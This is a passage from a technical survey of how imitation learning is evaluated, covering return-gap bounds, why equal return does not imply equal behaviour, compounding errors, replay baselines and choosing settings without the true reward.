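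For adversarial imitation, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many reward functions the method has to consider, not on the number of policies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares adversarial imitation with behavioral cloning for deterministic experts. Cloning needs demonstrations in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and the adversarial method in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the adversarial method can still need fewer if the reward is much simpler than the policy. For example, the goal of getting water to the table is simpler than the motor commands that achieve it. For a related family of methods, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a divergence between trajectory distributions shrinks as $1/n$ when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas earlier guarantees had the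 slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

### What a learning curve depends on

A statement such as "this method needs 25 demonstrations" is incomplete without a performance threshold. On Hopper, 25 demonstrations were enough for Ho and Ermon's behavioural clone to pass 90% of the expert's normalised score, but not 99%. The reward scale also matters, since a gap of ten points is 1% of a 1,000-point task and 10% of a 100-point task.

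The expert affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. Foster and colleagues made their simulated experts deterministic before recording demonstrations, which favours the fast $1/n$ rate. People can't remove the randomness from their own behaviour, so a person may have to give more demonstrations than curves from simulated experts suggest.

The environment determines how much a mistake reduces the return. A walker that can recover from a stumble may need far fewer demonstrations than one beside a cliff, even with the same expert and algorithm. The horizon, which researchers can sometimes choose, affects how much data each demonstration contains and often how hard the task is. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a study of agents that use a computer's command line, derives conditions under which training on only the first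 part of each demonstration gives a better guarantee than training on all of it.

Averaging across training runs can also hide whether a method meets the formal definition. Suppose the expert earns 100 points, and nine out of ten training runs produce an imitator that earns 95, while the tenth produces one that earns nothing. The average gap is 14.5 points, which fails a ten-point threshold, even though the method keeps the gap below ten points with 90% probability. Plotting every training run would show both facts.

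### Are demonstrations the right thing to count?

Demonstrations differ in cost, and the unit used to count them can change which method performs better. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled states instead of whole episodes. Their version of DAgger asks the expert about one state per rollout. For a deterministic expert, its bound is better than cloning's if a label costs less than $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded state–action pair. For the walker with $R=1{,}000$ and $\mu=5$, that threshold is 200. It comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it is not a reliable guide for budgeting. In experiments on four simulated robots, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

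Johns (2021) argues in *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning* that robot researchers should measure time instead of data. The paper distinguishes clock time, which is how long the robot takes to learn, from human time, which is how long a person has to supervise it. Clock time might matter more in a factory, and human time in a household.

Ranking methods by human time instead of number of demonstrations can reverse their order. Suppose one method needs ten one-minute demonstrations and 200 practice attempts, and a person spends 30 seconds resetting the table after each attempt, for a total of 110 minutes of human time. Another method needs 60 one-minute demonstrations and no practice, which takes 60 minutes if resetting between demonstrations takes no time. The first method looks six times as efficient on a learning curve, but it takes nearly twice as much of the person's time. Adversarial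 imitation is open to this objection on a physical robot, since it reduces the number of demonstrations by practising a great deal.

Johns examined 19 imitation-learning papers from a 2020 robotics conference and found that none reported success against either kind of time. Thirteen of the methods would have needed regular resetting in real use. Johns concedes that human time is hard to measure fairly, because researchers who act as teachers may be quicker with their own method. As one remedy, Johns suggests that simulators add a fixed time penalty for every reset. Human time seems the better measure for someone deciding which method to use on a real robot, but demonstration counts are better for testing theory and much easier to reproduce.

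Gavenski and colleagues object that efficiency alone can mislead. An imitator that learns a task from a single demonstration looks very efficient, but it is of little use if it acts unsafely or fails in other situations. They recommend measuring factors such as safety alongside the number of demonstrations. The learning curve can still be correct, but it doesn't measure these other factors.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers safety more broadly than a learning curve, which measures only the reward that the researchers chose. The guarantee limits the distance between the imitator's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories, so it applies to any reward with a total of at most $R$, including one that penalises dangerous actions. It assumes that the imitator works in the environment where the expert was recorded, so it doesn't cover other situations.

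## Why equal return does not imply equal behaviour

The bounds in the previous section imply that an imitator behaving almost exactly like the expert must earn a similar return. The converse does not hold, so similar returns are not enough to infer similar behaviour.

### From similar behaviour to similar return

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the trajectory distributions of the expert and the imitator in the same environment. The total variation distance between them is half the sum, over all trajectories $\tau$, of the difference between their probabilities:

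$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_{\tau}\big|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no trajectory can occur under both. It is also the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event. At a distance of 0.1, if the expert passes the stove in 30% of episodes, the imitator passes it in 20% to 40%.

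If the total reward $G(\tau)$ always lies between 0 and $R$, then

$$\big|J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\big|\le R\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The proof is short:

1. The gap is the sum of $(P(\tau)-Q(\tau))\,G(\tau)$ over all trajectories.
2. Consider the trajectories that are more likely under the expert. Their total excess probability is exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, because both distributions sum to one and any excess on some trajectories has to match a shortfall on others. They therefore add at most $R\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ to the gap.
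3. The remaining trajectories can only lower the sum, since $G$ is never negative. Swapping the two policies gives the same limit on the imitator's lead.

For any two policies, some way of scoring whole trajectories reaches this limit. It assigns $R$ to every trajectory that the expert produces more often than the imitator does, and zero to the rest. Total variation therefore measures the largest gap between the two policies that any scoring of trajectories could produce.

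Foster and colleagues use a different measure, the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 to 2. The square roots make it more sensitive to behaviour that one policy never shows than to small shifts in proportions. If the expert always turns left and the imitator does so 99% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.01 and $D_H^2$ is also about 0.01. If the expert turns left 50% of the time and the imitator 51%, the total variation distance is still 0.01, but $D_H^2$ is only about 0.0001.

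For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the performance gap is at most $4R\cdot D_H^2$. This bound can fail when the expert is not deterministic, as with the 50% expert. If turning right gives a reward of $R$ and turning left gives none, the returns differ by $0.01R$, but the bound would be only $0.0004R$.

### Two routes with the same score

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a cup across the room and arriving with the cup at least nine-tenths full. The expert always goes round the left side of a sofa, and the imitator always goes round the right. Neither ever fails, so both have an expected return of 10 and the performance gap is zero. But they have no trajectory in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and $D_H^2$ is 2, the largest values possible. The bound still holds because it only requires the gap to be at most 10.

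Whether the difference matters depends on what is on the right. If the floor there is clear, the imitator has found another good route. But suppose an extension lead is on the floor, and the imitator splashes a few drops on it on one trip in 20. The cup still arrives nearly full, so the imitator gets 10 every time, and running more test episodes won't lower its score. A second reward that gave 0 for trips on which the lead got wet would average 10 for the expert and 9.5 for the imitator.

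The expert may have gone left because of the lead. If so, the demonstrations contained a useful precaution that the comparison of returns did not detect.

### Equal return under every reward

One remedy is to score the same behaviour with more than one reward. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes expected return as a product of rewards and these visit frequencies:

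$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} r_h(s,a)\,d_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

For a fixed reward function $r$, two policies earn the same return exactly when their visit frequencies satisfy a single linear equation. In a room with 100 squares, four possible moves and 200 steps, each policy has 80,000 such frequencies, one for each combination of square, move and step. The dynamics make many of them depend on each other, but one more equation still leaves the policies free to differ in many ways.

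If two policies have equal expected returns under every reward function that depends on state, action and step, then all their visit frequencies are equal. Take the reward that gives one point for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and nothing for anything else. The expected return under this reward is the visit frequency $d_h^\pi(s,a)$, so two policies with equal returns must have the same frequency there. The same argument applies to every other state, action and step.

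If two policies have the same state–action frequencies at each step, and both choose actions based only on the current state and step, they also choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they reach. This is because the probability of an action in a state is the frequency of the state–action pair divided by the frequency of the state.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of imitation on this idea. A moment is the average of some function of a policy's states and actions, such as the average number of steps it spends within a metre of the stove. If the imitator matches the expert on every moment in a collection that includes the true reward, it earns the expert's return, even if nobody knows the true reward. Training becomes a game in which an opponent looks for the function whose average differs most between the imitator and the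 expert, and the imitator adjusts its policy to reduce that difference. Adversarial imitation methods use a game of this kind.

Swamy and colleagues also show that it matters which states the comparison uses. In a 100-step version of their cliff example, suppose an imitator walks off the edge at the first step with probability 0.1 and otherwise acts exactly like the expert. Its average disagreement with the expert is only 0.001 per step in the expert's states, but it spends about a tenth of all steps at the bottom of the cliff. In their worst-case bounds, a difference of $\varepsilon$ per step gives a gap proportional to $\varepsilon H$ when the comparison uses the imitator's own rollouts, and to $\varepsilon H^2$, as in the classical bound for cloning, when it uses only the expert's states.

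The guarantee covers only the reward functions in the collection. A researcher who compares policies on speed and spillage will still miss the wet extension lead. Including every possible reward would catch it, but would also count harmless differences, such as which side of the sofa the robot passes when both are clear. The researcher therefore has to decide which differences matter, and can then score the same recorded rollouts with several rewards without running the robot again.

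### Returns that vary differently

Two policies with the same average return can also differ greatly in how much their returns vary between episodes, which is why the standard protocol includes reporting the standard deviation. An expert that always earns 10 points and an imitator that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same expected return, but their standard deviations are 0 and 10. A user who needs consistent results would much prefer the expert.

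Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, propose training the imitator to match the expert's whole distribution of returns, so that it also copies the expert's attitude to risk. They have in mind experts such as drivers and investors, who may accept a lower average to avoid a disaster. They measure the difference between two return distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Wasserstein distance:

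$$W(p,q)=\int\big|F_p(x)-F_q(x)\big|\,dx,$$

where $F_p(x)$ is the probability of a return of at most $x$ under $p$. This equals the smallest average amount by which returns have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example every return has to move by 10 points, so the distance is 10.

If the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the averages of the worst 10% of episodes differ by at most $10\varepsilon$. Total variation would be a poor choice here because it treats returns of 10 and 9.99 as completely different. Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching return distributions in total variation can take exponentially many demonstrations. For a task with 11 states and 10 steps, nearly a billion demonstrations may be too few, even if the learner knows the reward and the dynamics.

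Copying an attitude to risk can also require memory. For example, a courier's first job of the day might earn one point or nothing, with equal odds, depending on traffic. The courier then returns to the depot and either takes a second job, which always earns one point, or goes home. The expert goes home if the first job earned a point and otherwise takes the second, so it earns exactly one point every day.

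An imitator that observes only that it is at the depot can't base its choice on how the first job went. If it takes the second job on half of all days, it has the same visit frequencies as the expert and the same expected return under every reward in the previous section. But it gets no points on a quarter of days and two points on another quarter. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5, and the imitator can't reduce this distance by changing how often it takes the second job. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a distance of at least 0.5 can be unavoidable for policies without memory, even in a three-step task.

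One solution is to let the policy also see the total reward so far, rounded to keep the number of possible totals manageable. It was tested on 50 randomly generated tasks with two states, two actions and five steps, using experts with memory. With 20 demonstrations, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.099 for ordinary cloning and 0.081 for the new method. With 10,000 demonstrations, the distances were 0.068 and 0.005. When the experts had no memory, ordinary cloning did slightly better. On tasks with 300 states, neither method got below 0.16.

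These tasks are tiny and artificial, and the method needs the reward during training, whereas imitation learning usually doesn't. Evaluation is easier because a researcher who has scored the rollouts already has all the returns, and can compare the expert's and imitator's return distributions instead of only their averages.

Even identical return distributions don't imply identical behaviour. The two robots that go round opposite sides of the sofa both earn 10 points in every episode.

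### States the test never reaches

A policy also determines what the robot would do in states that never occur during the test. Changing the policy in those states does not affect the return, the visit frequencies or the total variation distance, because these depend only on what happens in the test environment. An imitator could therefore match the expert perfectly by every measure so far and still fail when someone moves the furniture, so robustness needs separate evidence even when there is good evidence of fidelity.

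Suppose the expert and the imitator earn the same return in the test. In deployment, a fraction $q$ of episodes start in an untested state $u$, perhaps with the robot facing a wall, and the rest go as before. If $J_u(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from that state, the performance gap in deployment is

$$q\,\big(J_u(\pi^\star)-J_u(\hat\pi)\big)\le qR.$$

Suppose a robot starts a fraction $q$ of its episodes in state $u$, facing a wall, and the expert earns 10 from $u$ while the imitator earns nothing. If their returns from all other starting states are equal, the gap in average return is $10q$. The gap is 0.5 if 5% of episodes start in $u$, but 10 in a new home where the charging dock faces the wall and every episode starts there. The original test provides no estimate of $q$ or of either return from $u$.

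A test can also miss states that occur under its own conditions. If a dangerous situation arises in 2% of episodes, the probability that none of 50 independent test episodes includes it is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. With five episodes, which some published studies use, it is about 90%.

Rollouts are good at finding states that the imitator reaches through its own mistakes, such as the spot where the cloned Mario player got stuck. A rollout that enters such a state loses reward, which lowers the average return if it happens often enough. Checking the imitator's predictions on the expert's recordings would miss these states.

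### Small errors that grow

Checking predictions on recordings is nonetheless tempting because it requires no robot, and for self-driving cars it is far cheaper and safer than a test drive. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, even a tiny difference counts as a disagreement, so researchers measure how large the differences are. For a deterministic imitator, the error on expert data in Simchowitz and colleagues' analysis is

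$$E_{\text{data}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}\big\|\hat\pi(s_h)-\pi^\star(s_h)\big\|^2},$$

where the average runs over the states that the expert visits. The execution error is the imitator's expected cost minus the expert's when each controls the system itself. Their result on exponential growth compares the two: in some tasks, the error on expert data can be small while the execution error is larger by a factor proportional to $1.05^H$, up to a fixed ceiling. That expression is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

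A simplified version of their argument shows how this can happen. The task is to keep a cart on a line, and $x$ is the cart's distance from the line. At each step, the system multiplies $x$ by either 1.05 or −1.05 and then adds the action $u$. The sign never changes, but the imitator doesn't know which it is. The expert knows the sign and keeps the cart exactly on the line, so every recording shows $x=0$ and $u=0$, which is consistent with either sign.

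Suppose a small error at the start leaves the imitator's cart 0.1 mm from the line. A smooth policy that outputs zero on the line behaves roughly like $u=kx$ near it, for some $k$. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $1.05+k$ if the sign is positive and by $-1.05+k$ if it is negative. Making $k$ negative to shrink the first multiplier increases the size of the second, so at least one of them always has a size of 1.05 or more. If this approximation holds throughout, 0.1 mm can grow to more than 1.7 metres after 200 steps.

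This cart would drift away even if nobody touched it, but the main theorem also covers stable systems. The proof uses two possible systems, each of which can move in two directions. The recordings show how the expert reacts in one direction, and they are the same for both systems. Any smooth imitator that copies this reaction makes at least one of the two systems unstable in the other direction. An imitator that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

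The theorem has several conditions:

- The imitator learns only from recordings and doesn't know the dynamics. It can't practise or ask the expert for more advice.
- The policy is smooth, so a small change in the state produces only a small change in the action.
- The policy responds only to the current state. Any randomness it adds is the same in every state.
- The recordings leave out some of the directions in which the imitator can go wrong.

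How the imitator learns from the recordings makes no difference, and the result holds even if it knows the cost.

Breaking one of these conditions can remove the problem. An imitator whose action depends on the time as well as the state can alternate between $u=-1.05x$ and $u=1.05x$, which brings the cart back to the line within two steps, whichever sign is correct. Spread-out recordings also help, because if the expert's cart had sometimes started off the line, its corrections would have revealed the sign. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, if the recordings are spread widely enough and the expert stabilises the system, the horizon multiplies the error on expert data instead of appearing as an exponent.

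Action chunking is a more practical exception. The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially in stable systems if the chunks are long enough. During a chunk the imitator doesn't react to its own errors, so the system has time to damp them. Predicting ten actions but executing only the first doesn't give the same protection.

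Chunking is unreliable when the system itself is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in unstable systems with enough dimensions, the error can grow like $2^H$ for every kind of imitator, including one with memory, so the demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues propose slightly disturbing the expert's actions in some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small errors, without anyone querying the expert again after training begins. They recommend leaving some demonstrations undisturbed, because noise in all of them can pull the imitator away from the expert's normal path.

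Recent robot experiments suggest that reducing compounding errors is only part of the reason action chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 LIBERO tasks. They could predict a person's action more accurately from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one, perhaps partly because people take time to react. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did at least as well as one that executed chunks. A chunked policy also gained some of the benefits of averaging several models, because it learns to predict actions at many different delays.

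*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that compounding errors matter but don't explain the whole benefit. Their effect was large with 100 demonstrations. Beyond 200, more data only slightly reduced the best number of actions to execute at a time. Exponential growth may therefore be uncommon in robot tasks with plenty of data, but a low prediction error doesn't rule it out.

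Simchowitz and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloned policy on a task built from their proof, with episodes of 32 steps. During training, its error on held-out expert data kept falling while its performance in rollouts got worse. Anyone who used the held-out error to decide when to stop would have kept training a worsening policy. In the same experiments, random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable enough to absorb them. The task was designed to be difficult, so such a sharp reversal may be rare.

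## Experiments in the environment where the expert was recorded

A simple way to check the standard protocol is to run it on an agent that has learned almost nothing. If that agent scores about as well as the expert, a high score under the protocol is weak evidence that an imitator has learned the task.

### Agents that repeat recordings

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) ran two such agents in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*. One played MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to reach a flag on the hill. The environment subtracts one point per step, and researchers count it as solved at an average return of −110 or better. The agent repeated a single recorded sequence of expert actions in order, without looking at the car's position or speed. The recording had a return of −106.45, which is probably an average, since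 a single episode should have a whole-number return. Over 100 new episodes, the replay averaged −104.87, with a standard deviation of 0.86. They report that replay also came close to the expert in CartPole, but give no figures.

The other agent controlled Hopper, the one-legged robot. At each step, the agent found the recorded state closest to its own and took the action the expert had taken there. It earned 3,530 points on average, compared with the expert's 3,536.

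The MountainCar result is stronger evidence against the standard test than the Hopper result, because the MountainCar agent passed without using its observations. The Hopper agent does react to its state, and looking up the nearest example is a reasonable way to learn from data. Its score shows only that an imitator can pass without having learned how to act in states unlike the recorded ones.

Hopper isn't easy for every imitator, since Ho and Ermon's clone did little better than random with four demonstrations. The difficulty was partly deliberate. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that Ho and Ermon, like many later researchers, kept only every $n$-th state–action pair from their recordings to make the task harder for cloning. This thinning would also leave a nearest-state agent with fewer examples to copy, so it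 might no longer score near-perfectly.

### Narrow starting conditions

Replay works when a new episode starts almost where the recording did. To measure how close the starts are, Gavenski and Rodrigues drew 100,000 new starting states for each environment and compared each state with the closest training data. They used the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that describe two states.

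| Environment | Total distance | Average per number in the state |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.0021 | 0.0010 |
| CartPole | 0.0380 | 0.0095 |
| Hopper | 2.3931 | 0.2175 |
| Walker2d | 5.4045 | 0.3179 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.5915 | 0.7406 |

If the MountainCar agent starts a thousandth of a unit from the recorded position, repeating the recorded pushes takes it along almost the same path. More recordings also shrink the distance between a new starting position and the nearest recorded one.

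The table explains the Hopper result less well. Hopper's distance per number is about 200 times MountainCar's, but the two use different units, so the ratio means little. Gavenski and Rodrigues instead attribute the result to the environment, in which the robot keeps hopping even when an action is somewhat off. They also compared whole episodes and found that the states in Hopper test episodes were distributed almost exactly as in training, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.0023. An agent that rarely strays from the recorded states can usually find a good action to copy.

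Some tasks are hard even from familiar starting conditions. Ahmed and Begum, in *TAIL-Safe*, describe modern robot policies that often fail even under their training conditions, because small differences at the start lead to growing errors. Replay would probably do badly on such tasks, so a high score would be more informative. Researchers could test this by adding a replay agent to their baselines, since it needs only one recording and no training.

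Later proposals mostly change how imitators are tested. Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, a benchmark with separate mazes for training and testing. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski and colleagues argue that success should mean recombining learned skills in new situations instead of replaying them perfectly.

### A high return from staying upright

An imitator can also earn a high return because its training signal happens to favour the right outcome. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found an example in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 50 design choices in which they trained over 500,000 agents.

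Let $D$ be the probability that the classifier in adversarial imitation gives to a state–action pair having come from the expert, which reverses Ho and Ermon's convention. Two common substitute rewards are

$$r_1=-\log(1-D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_2=\log D-\log(1-D).$$

The reward $r_1$ is always positive, so every extra step adds to the total, however little the imitator resembles the expert. Suppose a walker moves so unlike the expert that $D=0.1$ at every step, but it stays up for 1,000 steps. Its total under $r_1$ is about 105. A second walker imitates the expert better, with $D=0.5$ at every step, but falls after 50 steps and gets about 35. Under $r_2$, the first walker's total is about −2,197 and the second's is zero.

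Four of the locomotion tasks in the study end the episode when the robot falls, and a task with a simulated hand ends it when the hand drops a pen. Longer episodes usually mean better performance in these tasks, and $r_1$ did much better than $r_2$ on them. Orsini and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias towards long episodes caused much of the learning. The advantage disappeared when they added an "absorbing state", an artificial state that follows the end of an episode and lets the classifier assign a reward to having stopped. Without that control, a researcher could mistake learning to prolong episodes for successful imitation.

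### Return, a classifier and a next-state model

*Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2023) reports two measures besides return. Its method, SAIL, learns from recordings that contain states but no actions. One network predicts which action led from each recorded state to the next, and the policy learns from these predictions. A generator predicts the next state from the current one and the policy's action, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the imitator's.

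Monteiro and colleagues wanted a normalised score near 1, a discriminator accuracy near 50%, which is what guessing would achieve, and a low generator error. A high score with an accurate discriminator would mean that the imitator had learned to do the task in its own way. These are their results:

| Environment | Normalised score | Discriminator accuracy | Generator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 49.4% | 0.0015 |
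| MountainCar | 0.98 | 49.8% | 0.0029 |
| Acrobot | 0.99 | 50.1% | 0.8685 |
| LunarLander | 0.81 | 49.1% | 0.0308 |

No imitator in any of the four environments matched the expert's return while behaving recognisably differently from the expert. The measures disagreed in two other ways. One was in Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The generator's error there was far higher than in the other environments, despite a nearly perfect score. Monteiro and colleagues attribute this to the environment's larger numbers, and the error did fall a lot during training, from about 2.5. Errors of this kind can't be compared between environments without rescaling.

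In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, the discriminator couldn't distinguish the imitator from the expert, yet the imitator earned clearly less reward. If the two had the same trajectory distribution, their expected returns would be equal, so the discriminator probably failed to detect a difference between their distributions.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a classifier sees one trajectory, which has an equal chance of coming from the expert's distribution $P$ or the imitator's distribution $Q$. Let $A$ be the set of trajectories that it labels "expert". Then

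$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12P(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-Q(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P(A)-Q(A)\big)\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The last step holds because total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Rearranging gives $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge2\times\text{accuracy}-1$. High accuracy can therefore establish that two policies differ. For example, an accuracy of 90% means the distance is at least 0.8. An accuracy of 50% is compatible with any distance, because low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak.

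SAIL's discriminator may have been weak. Its network was kept small to avoid overfitting, and the policy was trained to fool it. During training, it also evaluated the generator's predictions of the imitator's states rather than the states themselves. A new classifier trained on fresh rollouts from the finished policy would be a harder test.

The replay experiments also make the good results on CartPole and MountainCar less impressive. A replayed recording would probably fool the discriminator too, since it produces nearly the expert's trajectory from nearly the same start. On MountainCar, replay would outperform some learned policies. In Monteiro and colleagues' comparison, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method averaged −200, the same as random actions and about 95 points worse than the later replay agent.

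### Choosing settings without the reward

Every imitation method has settings, such as the learning rate, and researchers often try many combinations and keep the one with the highest return. A real imitation problem may have no reward to choose by, so Hussenot and colleagues asked how well other measures could replace it.

They trained over 10,000 agents on five simulated locomotion tasks and four tasks for a simulated hand. The methods were behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation, and PWIL, which uses reinforcement learning to bring the imitator's states and actions closer to the expert's. For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings with each of five random seeds. To simulate a researcher who can try only 25 combinations, they drew 25 at random, picked the best according to one measure, and looked up the true return of that policy. They did this 100 times for each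 measure.

| Measure used to choose | What it measures | Returns of the chosen policies |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference between the imitator's and the expert's actions in recorded states | At least 75% of the expert's for some methods and tasks |
| State divergence | Wasserstein distance between the states that the two visit | Best for all three methods, and close to the expert's on average |
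| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the imitator's states are to a network trained on the expert's states | Good in locomotion, worse in hand tasks |
| Imitation return | The substitute reward that the method itself learned | Usually worse than with action error |

Unlike state divergence, action error doesn't use rollouts, so it misses errors that lead the imitator away from the states the expert visited. It also favours cloning, which is trained to minimise it, even on tasks where another method does better. In adversarial imitation, the classifier changes throughout training, so an imitation return of 50 in one run may not indicate the same performance as 50 in another.

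When Hussenot and colleagues used the true return to choose settings and decide when to stop training, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Using any of the substitutes instead led to much lower returns on the hand tasks. Published results based on the true return can therefore overstate how well a method would work for someone who doesn't have access to that return.

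The size of this effect depends on how much the return varies between settings. Suppose the returns from different settings are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 25 will average about 80. If the researcher chooses by a measure unrelated to return, the result will average 60, and if the measure has a correlation of 0.5 with return (and the two are jointly normal), it will average about 70. The policy that scores 80 may really be that good, but the published score is misleading because the researcher used the returns to choose the policy, and imitation learning is supposed to work without them.

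Another option is to reuse settings chosen on a different task with a known reward, but this was unreliable. With settings chosen on Hopper, adversarial imitation reached a normalised score of 1.19 on Hopper but only 0.06 on Humanoid, where settings chosen on Humanoid scored 1.10. Choosing settings on several tasks worked better than choosing them on one, but not as well as using state divergence on the target task. Cloning's settings transferred better, as one might expect from a simpler method.

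Later work has confirmed that action error is unreliable and has looked for better measures that don't require running the robot. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) trained policies on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots and saved 12 versions from each training run. They ranked the versions by different measures and compared the rankings with success rates over 200 rollouts per version. Ranking by action error on held-out demonstrations had an average rank correlation of −0.22 with success (95% interval −0.62 to 0.20), and the version with the lowest error was never the most successful. The training loss, computed on the same demonstrations, did better, with a correlation of 0.52.

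An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that average action error can be a poor guide to success rate. They took a policy that put a lid on a box and disturbed its actions in two ways. Small disturbances throughout the task reduced its success rate by 4 percentage points. Larger ones at delicate moments, such as aligning the lid, reduced it by 40 points. The average action error changed by about 2.5% in both cases.

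Their own measure, RACE, ignores differences no larger than those between successful actions in similar states. It gives each step a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, then combines the scores for a demonstration of $T$ steps as

$$S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u.$$

Because the formula above multiplies the step scores, a serious error reduces the credit for every later step. In a ten-step demonstration, a policy that scores 0.1 at the third step and 1 at every other step has a plain average of 0.91, slightly better than the 0.9 of a policy that scores 0.9 at every step. Under the formula, the first policy gets 0.28 and the second gets 0.59.

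RACE's average rank correlation with success was 0.83 on held-out demonstrations, but Kim and colleagues adjusted its settings for each task. With the same settings for all tasks, its average correlation across several sources of recordings fell from 0.80 to 0.69. RACE also can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error, so Kim and colleagues still recommend testing the chosen versions in rollouts.

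Substitutes have also worked for choosing training data. *DataMIL* (2025) found that selecting data with a measure that needs no rollouts led to only slightly worse performance on four simulated robot tasks than selecting it by true rollout success.

### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Most simulated benchmarks use another program as the expert, which makes demonstrations easy to produce. Orsini and colleagues tested whether conclusions from such data also hold for human demonstrations. For two of their tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had demonstrations from both a person and a trained program.

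The best design depended on who had given the demonstrations. With the program's demonstrations, the reward $r_2$ worked best, and giving the classifier actions as well as states helped on most tasks. With human demonstrations, $r_1$ worked better, as did giving the classifier only states, using smaller classifiers, and guarding more strongly against overfitting. A researcher who compared designs only on program-generated demonstrations could therefore recommend the wrong one for human demonstrations.

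People may pause to think, so the most common recorded action in a state can be to do nothing. They may also act on what they remember. In these recordings, people decided when to stop, while the imitator always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. That can make an exact match impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that $r_1$ works better here because, with an ideal classifier, it corresponds to a divergence with an upper limit. The divergence for $r_2$ can become infinite if the imitator visits even one state that the expert never visits.

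Comparing returns is also less meaningful when the reward isn't what the person was trying to maximise. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but some people may have stopped opening it slightly before that point. An imitator that opened the door all the way would then score higher than one that copied them faithfully. Some of the hammering demonstrations had low returns and were probably failures.

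These results are a warning more than a general rule, because they come from only two tasks, both affected by the mismatch in episode length. Orsini and colleagues also say that two environments are too few for general conclusions. Some later findings are consistent with the warning. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues found that old camera images predicted people's actions better than current ones, which fits the idea that people don't respond only to the present state. Kim and colleagues found that the source of recordings matters for evaluation too. When they replaced held-out demonstrations with successful rollouts from another policy, the training loss's correlation with success fell from 0.52 to −0.10. They weren't comparing people with programs, so their result supports the broader point about data sources but not the specific one about human data.

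### When reward and resemblance rise together

In some settings, return is a fair guide to how closely an imitator resembles its expert. Foster and colleagues trained clones of a Walker2d expert on 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each. At various points in training, they estimated the squared Hellinger distance between each clone's trajectories and the expert's, and plotted it against the clone's average reward. The two were closely related, with reward rising as the distance fell.

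They did this for one training run with the logarithmic loss and one with squared error. The Hellinger distance tracked reward well in both runs. The loss on held-out demonstrations also tracked reward well in the logarithmic-loss run, but it was less reliable in the squared-error run, where some versions of the clone had similar held-out losses but quite different rewards.

Several features of the experiment probably helped. The expert was deterministic, and the clone could represent it exactly. There were plenty of demonstrations, and the clone was tested in the environment where they were recorded. The reward also depends on much of what the walker does, since it adds points for moving forward and staying upright and deducts points for forceful actions. A walker with a different gait will often move at a different speed or use more force, which affects its reward. In contrast, a reward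 that depends only on whether a cup arrives nearly full doesn't measure the route it took.

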